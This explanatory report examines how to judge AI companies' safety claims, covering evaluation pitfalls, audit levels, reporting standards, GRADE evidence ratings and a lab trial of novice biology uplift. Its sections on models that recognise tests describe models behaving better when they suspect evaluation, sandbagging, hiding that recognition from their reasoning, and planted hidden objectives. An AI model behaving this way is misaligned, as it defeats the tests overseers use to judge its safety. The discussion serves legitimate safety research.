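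Firms faced few consequences for missing their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found that failure had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or the firms' environmental scores. According to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, the media mostly relied on what firms disclosed about their own results. Altiorem's summary of the study points out that announcing a target had improved both media sentiment and the firms' ratings for environmental and social conduct. A firm could therefore benefit from announcing a target and later not publicize that it had missed it.

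Anthropic has been more open than those 320 firms. When it retired the Constitution goal, it announced the decision, admitted what it hadn't done and kept the old wording online. But its goals are harder to check than a target in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and outsiders still learn the results mainly from Anthropic.

Four more of Anthropic's goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027. If the company neither meets one of them nor mentions it in its next Risk Report, due by February, readers should count that goal as missed.

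## What can a test of an AI model show, and how is that support rated today?

Companies support many of their safety findings with tests. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives novices no significant help in making biological weapons. It can't find out by asking novices to make some, so it has to get from a test to the claim in several steps:

1. The testers choose a task that stands in for the danger, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory procedure.
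2. They try to draw out the model's full ability with good instructions, tools and repeated attempts. Researchers call this elicitation.
3. They mark the answers and calculate a score.
4. They compare the score with a threshold, such as the average score of human experts.
5. They infer what people could do with the model in the real world.

A mistake at any one of these steps can make the claim wrong, even if the testers did everything else well.

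### Where the steps go wrong

The format of a test can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included a virology test on solving problems in laboratory work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. The easier format had probably stopped separating good models from very good ones, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. When OpenAI released the report, SecureBio hadn't yet published its advice to use the harder format.

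A model that fails a task today may succeed tomorrow with better instructions. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and that several companies treat it as an upper bound. They reviewed frameworks from early 2025 and before, and OpenAI's current framework does call any single round of tests a lower bound. But outsiders still struggle to judge how hard testers tried to bring out a model's full abilities, which is called elicitation. Reed and colleagues examined reports on three leading models from 2025 (o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and found that none gave full details of elicitation.

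Scores are also less exact than they look. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. If a model gets half of them right, its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Anthropic didn't publish an example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only remembering facts.

A test score has to be compared with a threshold to show whether a model's abilities are worrying. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models, which showed that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of that test.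 None of the three reports stated concretely what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. Without such a statement, a company can decide which scores are worrying after seeing its results.

The last inference, from a model's quiz score to how much it would help someone make one of these weapons, is the largest. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes making them as work that needs knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to have bottlenecks. A model would mostly help through repeated conversations over a long time, and a quiz hardly resembles that. A novice might still fail in the laboratory with a model that aces the quiz, or might get past a bottleneck after months of advice from a mediocre one. In medicine, GRADE lowers its rating when the evidence is this indirect.

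Even an accurate test may cover only part of what a company runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to treat one component as if it represented the whole company. A company may test one version of a model while its staff or selected customers use another, or it may change a filter the week after the test. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, ran without biological-weapons filters for eleven months. Someone testing the public product during that time could have correctly reported that its filters were on.

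### Models that recognise tests

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, but the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

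This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. Some do mention it unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

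The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting that a situation was fake. In some versions of the experiment, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This is fairly direct evidence that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

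*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, distinguishes detecting a test from behaving differently in response, and warns that a safety claim can mislead if it doesn't specify which one the researchers measured. Detecting a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests if they detect that nothing real is at stake.

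Newer models may be harder to check for awareness of being tested. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that models behave slightly differently depending on who they think is asking, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, as saying that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones. If a company reports that its model mentions testing less often, the model may therefore be recognising fewer tests, or it may be recognising them without mentioning it.

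Whether a model notices that it is being tested matters most in tests of how it chooses to behave. A model can't do well in a virology exam merely by noticing that it is an exam, although it may sometimes find a way to cheat. But it can do badly on purpose, so a high score for a dangerous ability is usually better evidence than a low one. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to minimise the risk of models deliberately underperforming and to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, according to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception.

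### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers attack a model's filters 300 times and the filters stop every attack. The filters may still fail occasionally. If they fail with probability p on each attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

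(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attacks, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were above 1 per cent, the testers would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

A failure rate of 1 per cent would let through 1,000 of 100,000 attacks. The testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Readers therefore learn very little from "we found no failures" unless they also know the number of attempts.

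The formula also makes two assumptions that testers of AI models can seldom satisfy. The trials have to be independent, but 300 rewordings of one trick may be closer to a single trial. The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, and a real attacker will look for different ones. This is a good reason to pay outsiders to attack a model, as Anthropic does. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its reward scheme and other attacks had found a few potentially effective ways past its new filters, which it then fixed.

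### What a pass is worth

A pass is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. For example, experts might think a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and give it a test that safe models pass 95 per cent of the time and dangerous ones 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe and 760 of those would pass. The other 200 would be dangerous and 60 of those would pass. Of the 820 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

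If dangerous models pass 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because the testers are bad at elicitation or the models recognise the test, then 160 dangerous models pass. They make up about 17 per cent of the 920 models that pass. The company could publish "our model passed" in both cases, but in the second the experts have hardly any reason to change their minds.

| How often dangerous models pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
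|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 78% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, dangerous models pass as often as safe ones, so the experts might as well not have run the test.

This calculation is Bayes' theorem, and it shows why two people can disagree after seeing the same result without either making a mistake. With the better test, a sceptic who starts at 50 per cent will still be at 24 per cent after a pass, while an optimist who starts at 2 per cent will end below 1 per cent. More tests should bring them closer together, and a second, independent pass would lower the experts' 7 per cent to about 2 per cent. But a model that recognised the first test may well recognise the second, in which case the second pass adds little evidence.

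The 20 per cent and the pass rates are invented. Readers most need the real pass rate for dangerous models, but it is the hardest number to get because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous. Researchers can instead train a model to have a particular flaw and check whether a test catches it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists earlier uses of the method, including models with hidden objectives and models whose deceptive behaviour survived safety training. A test that misses most planted flaws is clearly poor, but even a test that catches them all may miss flaws that arise naturally, if those look different.

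### "We cannot rule it out"

Like OpenAI's statement about Astra, "we cannot rule it out" describes the limits of the evidence and doesn't mean "probably". If a company rules out a danger only when its probability is below 1 per cent, a pass on the better test above wouldn't be enough, because it still leaves a 7 per cent chance.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, the stronger set in its old policy, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It wrote that it had "not determined" whether the model required them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold to do without them. Opus 4 was clearly better at tasks that stood in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its behavior differed in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return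 to the weaker protections if it found they were enough.

Anthropic also reached two stronger conclusions for the release. It determined that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protections, ASL-4. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that came out the same day, didn't approach the ASL-3 threshold, and released it under the weaker standard. Anthropic added new safeguards only because of the question it left open, whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections.

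A test can leave open whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained to *Time* about a new Claude model. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, as quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. He added that the model was close enough to the threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule the risk out. In the *Time* article itself, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo kept that uncertainty by writing that such models "might be capable" of helping terrorists. A headline saying that Claude could build bioweapons would have treated a lack of evidence that the model was safe as evidence that it was dangerous.

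Better models can make the phrase true, but because it is about evidence, worse tests can also make it true without any change in the model. Anthropic wrote that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, so some of its uncertainty in May 2025 came from the tests. The phrase is false if a company has a result that rules the danger out or shows that the danger is real.

It is also easier for a company to admit that it can't rule out a danger when it is ready for the consequences. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to use the ASL-3 protections on its next, most advanced model whether or not it had shown they were necessary. A company whose safeguards weren't ready would be under more pressure to conclude that it had ruled out the danger, which is the pressure Karnofsky described at the higher thresholds. A claim to have ruled out a danger therefore deserves more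 scrutiny than an admission that the company can't, especially when the admission would have delayed a release.

### Safety cases

Researchers have proposed several ways to rate the support for safety claims. The oldest, the safety case, comes from engineering. It is a structured argument for one main claim, such as that a model can't significantly help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The main claim rests on smaller ones, such as that the test tasks cover the skills an attacker needs and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Each smaller claim is listed with its evidence, so a critic can point to the exact claim she doubts.

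In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) asked how confident people should be in the main claim of a safety case. They applied an existing engineering method, Assurance 2.0, to a case that a model was unable to help with cyberattacks. This includes looking for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and they suggest how to decide which ones to investigate first. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but trying to do so could improve the safety case.

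For the claims at the bottom of the argument, language models replaced human experts in a Delphi panel, whose members give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the estimates are correct.

If a safety case depends on the five steps from task to real-world harm, and each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has only a 77 per cent chance of being sound. A model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad, so the remaining 23 per cent is not the chance that the model is dangerous. A company that publishes a number should make clear whether it means the chance that the argument is unsound or the chance that the model is dangerous.

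Companies use safety cases. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, quoted by Collman and colleagues, allowed general release of a model that had reached a threshold only after a governance body judged its safety case adequate. For Opus 4, Anthropic published a report similar to a safety case, in which it argues that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard for resisting misuse. The public version omits sensitive details that appear in the internal one.

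Rating confidence in safety cases is still mostly a research project. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that companies commit to writing safety cases at set points in a model's development and choose safeguards based partly on how much confidence those cases give them. At present, a company can call a case "adequate" without disclosing how close the decision was.

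### AI assurance levels

In January 2026 a new nonprofit called AVERI proposed a scale for outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded it. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At a higher level, the auditor has seen more and taken less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as AVERI saw it in January 2026 |
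|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly using the model as a customer would, with some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with internal records, staff interviews and the model without its safeguards | Problems in parts of the company that the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
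| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels rate how thoroughly an auditor investigated, not what the auditor found, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. They are especially useful for interpreting reassuring statements. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for AAL-1, in which an auditor with three weeks' access found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At that level, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. The statement "external experts found no evidence", with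 no level given, could rest on three weeks of work like this or on three years of work.

They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies with highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from demand for audits, though this doesn't make the distinctions between levels less sensible.

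AAL-1 mostly names existing practice. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compared it with the outside testing that AI companies already used. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as closer to a think tank than an auditor, though it plans to do some pilot audits. In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) called the scope proposed for AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the existing literature.

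METR's team at Anthropic has access similar to an employee's and may already see as much as an AAL-2 auditor would. But AAL-2 also requires safeguards for the auditor's independence, such as cooling-off periods between jobs, which working inside the company doesn't provide. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, instead criticized audits done at a distance. He thinks even a million documents are useless to an auditor who can't also talk to people.

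As of September, Krywko had found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. There has been some progress on the tests themselves. In 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the UK's institute, AISI (2026). In October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

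### STREAM

An outsider who can't audit a company can still check whether it has described its tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, elicitation, the model's results, comparisons such as human scores, and how the company interpreted the results. The groups follow the steps from task to claim fairly closely, so a reader can use STREAM as a checklist for reading a system card.

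Reed and colleagues used it on the three reports from 2025. Two of the researchers normally assessed each test separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies to object before finalising the results. On the best-reported test in each report, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. At least one report earned at least partial credit on 16 of the 23 criteria, and none did on the other seven, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others.

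These results are a baseline, since the companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed. They cover only the more open companies, because Reed and colleagues left out those that had published too little to assess. STREAM also rates only the reporting, so a useless test can rate well if it is described carefully, and an excellent one can rate badly if the company barely mentions it. The first version excludes sessions in which experts attack a model and studies of how much it helps real people, both of which are often better evidence than a quiz.

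Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, extends this kind of assessment to any published safety claim. A reader scores the documentation from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories, then separately rates her confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. Keeping the two ratings separate is valuable because good documentation can otherwise be mistaken for good evidence. Confidence is high only if the methods are public and outsiders have meaningfully challenged or repeated the work. It is low if the claim depends mainly on redacted, unspecified or future evidence. So far, Samadi has demonstrated the method on only one passage, from OpenAI's framework. That passage was a promise to disclose test results, so the demonstration didn't show how well the method works on a finding.

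### Probabilistic risk assessment

Many readers want to know how likely a disaster is. None of these methods estimates that, but probabilistic risk assessment is meant to. Engineers used it in the Apollo space programme and later in nuclear power, where they trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method for AI systems. An assessor starts from features of a system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. She puts the likelihood and severity of each harm into broad bands, often spanning a factor of ten, and records her evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

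The bands are broad because AI lacks most of the conditions that make the method work in other fields. Engineers can often combine the known failure rates of a power system's parts, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into such parts. Its behaviour can also change with further training, and there is little history of disasters to count. An assessor therefore chooses a band largely by judgement, informed by tests that have all the weaknesses described above.

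Collman and colleagues think companies should publish numbers anyway. They object that none of the five frameworks they reviewed provided for estimating probabilities, and point out that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels that would make it stop. They argue that exposing the numbers to criticism is largely the reason to publish them. (One of the three, Joe Rogero, also helped to adapt the risk assessment method.) Barrett and colleagues had difficulty with a single cyber argument, which suggests that the numbers would be poor at first. Putting guesses in a table can also make them look more scientific than they are.

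Rating risk with numbers still seems better than using words such as "low", provided that the assumptions are stated too. If one assessor puts a risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, they can compare their workbooks to find the assumption behind the difference, which they couldn't do if both had written "low". Wisakanto and colleagues offer the workbook to developers, evaluators and regulators, but no leading AI company appears to have published a report card made with it.

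## How does GRADE rate evidence, and does it suit AI safety findings?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method that medical researchers use to rate how far people can trust the evidence about a treatment. Work on it began in 2000. Gordon Guyatt, a professor at McMaster University in Canada, acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) that its developers published so many papers over the next 20 years that the guidance became out of date and poorly organised. He and his colleagues therefore published a shorter version, Core GRADE, as a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2025.

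GRADE users rate the "certainty of evidence", or how sure one can be that an estimate is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. They rate it separately for each outcome, so the same trials may give high certainty about deaths and low certainty about side effects.

### From a question to a rating

The method has six steps:

1. Ask a precise question. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, divides it into four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome.
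2. Gather the relevant studies and combine their results into one estimate with a confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies.
3. Choose a threshold. This can be zero, if the question is whether the treatment has any effect, or the smallest effect that patients would think important.
4. Set the starting level. Randomised trials start at high. Other studies start at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody measured.
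5. Lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds.
6. Consider raising the rating if the studies weren't randomised but their results are unusually convincing.

| Reason to lower the rating | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The way researchers ran the studies may have pushed the results in one direction |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
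| Indirectness | The studies answer a somewhat different question from the one asked |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval is so wide that it crosses the threshold |
| Publication bias | Researchers or sponsors have probably held back unfavourable studies |

Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive.

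The WHO lists three reasons to raise a rating. The first is a large effect. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, and a hidden difference between families is unlikely to explain all of that. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment produces more of the effect. The third is that any likely bias would have hidden the effect, as when doctors give a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still do better than untreated patients. Core GRADE uses only the first two to raise a rating, but its users consider the direction of bias when deciding whether to lower one.

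The result is one of four levels of certainty, each with its own wording. With high certainty, reviewers write that a treatment "improves" an outcome. With moderate certainty, they write that it "likely improves" the outcome, and with low certainty, that it "may improve" it. With very low certainty, they write that they are very uncertain.

### Steroids for pneumonia

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation, for people who catch pneumonia outside hospital. Combining the randomised trials gives an estimate of 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients when treatment includes these drugs than when it does not (confidence interval 6 to 52 fewer).

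The evidence starts at high because it comes from randomised trials. If the reviewers only want to know whether steroids save any lives, they don't lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero. But if they want to know whether steroids save an important number of lives, and they set that at 10 or more per 1,000, they lower the rating to moderate, because the true number could be as low as 6. With a threshold of 5 per 1,000, the rating would stay at high (assuming no other problems). The same data can get different ratings, so readers need to know the threshold to interpret the rating.

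Guyatt and colleagues discuss another review of steroids for pneumonia that shows how to handle bias. Three well-run trials with 1,288 patients found that steroids shortened hospital stays by one day. Six trials at high risk of bias, with 359 patients in total, found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers relied only on the three well-run trials, so they didn't lower the rating for bias.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

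Under GRADE, a panel that writes medical guidelines judges the quality of the evidence separately from what to recommend. The strength of a recommendation depends on the quality of the evidence, but also on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013, *GRADE guidelines*).

Panels should usually avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low. In the 1990s, doctors urged women to take hormones after the menopause because observational studies suggested that this protected the heart. Randomised trials later showed that it didn't, at least for women well past the menopause. Equally weak evidence that hormones raised the risk of breast cancer turned out to be right. A weak recommendation would have made it easier for cautious women to decline.

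But Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which a strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence:

- A treatment may save the life of someone in immediate danger.
- The benefit is doubtful, but the harm or cost is well established, so the panel recommends against the treatment.
- Two treatments seem equally good on weak evidence, and one is clearly less harmful.
- Two treatments are equally good on strong evidence, and one may be more harmful.
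- The benefit is modest and well established, but the treatment might cause a catastrophe, so the panel recommends against it.

In all these cases, the panel would have little to regret if it turned out to be wrong. The example given for the last case is testosterone for men who have or may have prostate cancer. Good evidence shows that testosterone strengthens bones and muscles in men who lack it, and only weak evidence links it to prostate cancer, but a panel still recommended strongly against the treatment.

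Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections was similar, because the filters caused most users little inconvenience and leaving them out might have helped someone make a biological weapon. A person can therefore agree with the decision even if they think the evidence of danger was poor.

### Complaints about GRADE

The exceptions may have become too common. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* reports that 160 of 289 strong recommendations (55 per cent) in WHO guidelines that used GRADE rested on low or very low confidence in the estimates. Some would fit the five situations, especially since the WHO deals with many deadly diseases. But *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) still reserves strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence for "special circumstances", and it seems unlikely that these applied to more than half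 of the WHO's strong recommendations.

A letter to the *BMJ*, *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. Doing so is a misuse of the method, since anyone who applies it properly will lower the rating for bias. But people can easily quote a label such as "moderate certainty" without the reasoning behind it, and an AI company could misuse the label in the same way.

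GRADE also leaves a lot to judgement. Some reviewers count a study as being at high risk of bias if it has one serious flaw, while others require two or three. Guyatt and colleagues think one or two is reasonable, but they admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They recommend that reviewers state their rule and their reasons, so that others can disagree with a particular step.

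Critics also object that GRADE undervalues good observational studies by initially rating them as low-certainty evidence. For example, nobody has run a randomised trial of adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, because patients so obviously recover faster with it. GRADE's users can raise the rating when an effect is this obvious, so the objection applies mostly to treatments with real but modest effects.

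### A trial with 153 novices

Evidence about AI and biological weapons usually comes from quizzes, but one randomised trial has tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025.

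The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and had to work without human help, even to find out which materials they needed.

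Their five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus common in gene therapy as the example. The main outcome was completing three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

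The group with AI did better on most of the other measures. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after seeing the results, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that AI didn't help.

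### Rating the trial

Suppose a company cites this trial to support the claim "this model gives novices no serious help". Before rating the evidence, a reader has to decide which model the claim is about, what the novices are trying to do, and how much help is serious. The claim could mean that models from mid-2025 gave novices no serious help with these laboratory tasks, or that a model released in late 2026 gives them no serious help in making biological weapons.

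**Risk of bias** is low. An independent statistician handled the random allocation, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Participants knew whether they had AI, which might have affected how hard they tried, but enthusiasm for AI would have made it look more useful, not less. The researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, and these were split almost evenly between the groups. They lowered the amount of virus required for success after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group. None of this seems to justify a lower rating.

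**Inconsistency** can't arise with a single trial, but that doesn't make the evidence stronger. GRADE's users assess it by checking how far studies' estimates differ and how much their confidence intervals overlap (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 3*). Hong and colleagues mention a few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, but these had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

**Imprecision** is the biggest problem for both claims. GRADE's users convert relative effects into absolute numbers. About 66 of 1,000 novices with only the internet would succeed. With AI, the estimate is 14 fewer, but the interval runs from 50 fewer to 107 more. If "serious help" means 50 more successes per 1,000, the interval extends to more than twice that. A reader would have to lower the rating unless they considered a rise from 7 to 17 per cent unimportant.

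The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they observed, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

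To decide whether to lower the rating by one level or two, Guyatt and colleagues suggest asking which plain sentence fits the evidence better. Here, "the models likely gave little or no help" would mean lowering it one level, and "the models may have given little or no help" would mean lowering it two. With nine successes among 153 people, "may" seems right, so the rating falls two levels.

The two claims differ in **indirectness**. The trial directly addresses the claim about mid-2025 models and these tasks, but its evidence for the claim about weapons is much less direct. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the researchers supplied. But he might have more than eight weeks, could work more than four hours a day, and might not be a novice. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, and the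 users in all five were scientists.

The tasks may also be harder than misuse requires. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, the cell-growing task, where AI seemed to help most, may be more relevant than the complete sequence.

The models have also changed. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice was partly why the novices struggled, the trial may greatly understate how much a newer model would help.

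Medicine faced the same problem with covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths, but the omicron variant then replaced the earlier viruses, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies no longer worked well against it. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains that a WHO panel came to treat the original trials as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the antibodies without waiting for new trials. By the same reasoning, the evidence that newer models give better advice justifies lowering the rating for the second claim by two levels.

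**Publication bias** is a close judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the researchers registered their plan before the trial began, and the funders had no authority over the design. Without evidence that a trial went unpublished, the usual GRADE label would be "undetected".

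| | Mid-2025 models gave novices no serious help with these tasks | A late-2026 model gives novices no serious help in making biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Imprecision | Down two | Down two |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
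| Certainty | Low | Very low |

A more generous rater might lower the rating only once for imprecision. The first claim would then have moderate certainty, but the second would still have very low certainty.

### A company's own benchmark

Suppose a company makes the second claim, but its only evidence is that the model scored worse than human experts on the company's private quiz. No novices took part, and the company did not compare people with and without the model. The closest medical equivalent is a study that gives everyone the treatment and compares them with past patients. GRADE starts such a study at low certainty and almost always downgrades it to very low.

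The quiz score is also a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of new treatments for kidney failure, which early studies tested by measuring patients' calcium and phosphate levels instead of fractures and heart attacks. They would lower the rating of this evidence by two levels, because a change in blood chemistry may not lead to fewer fractures.

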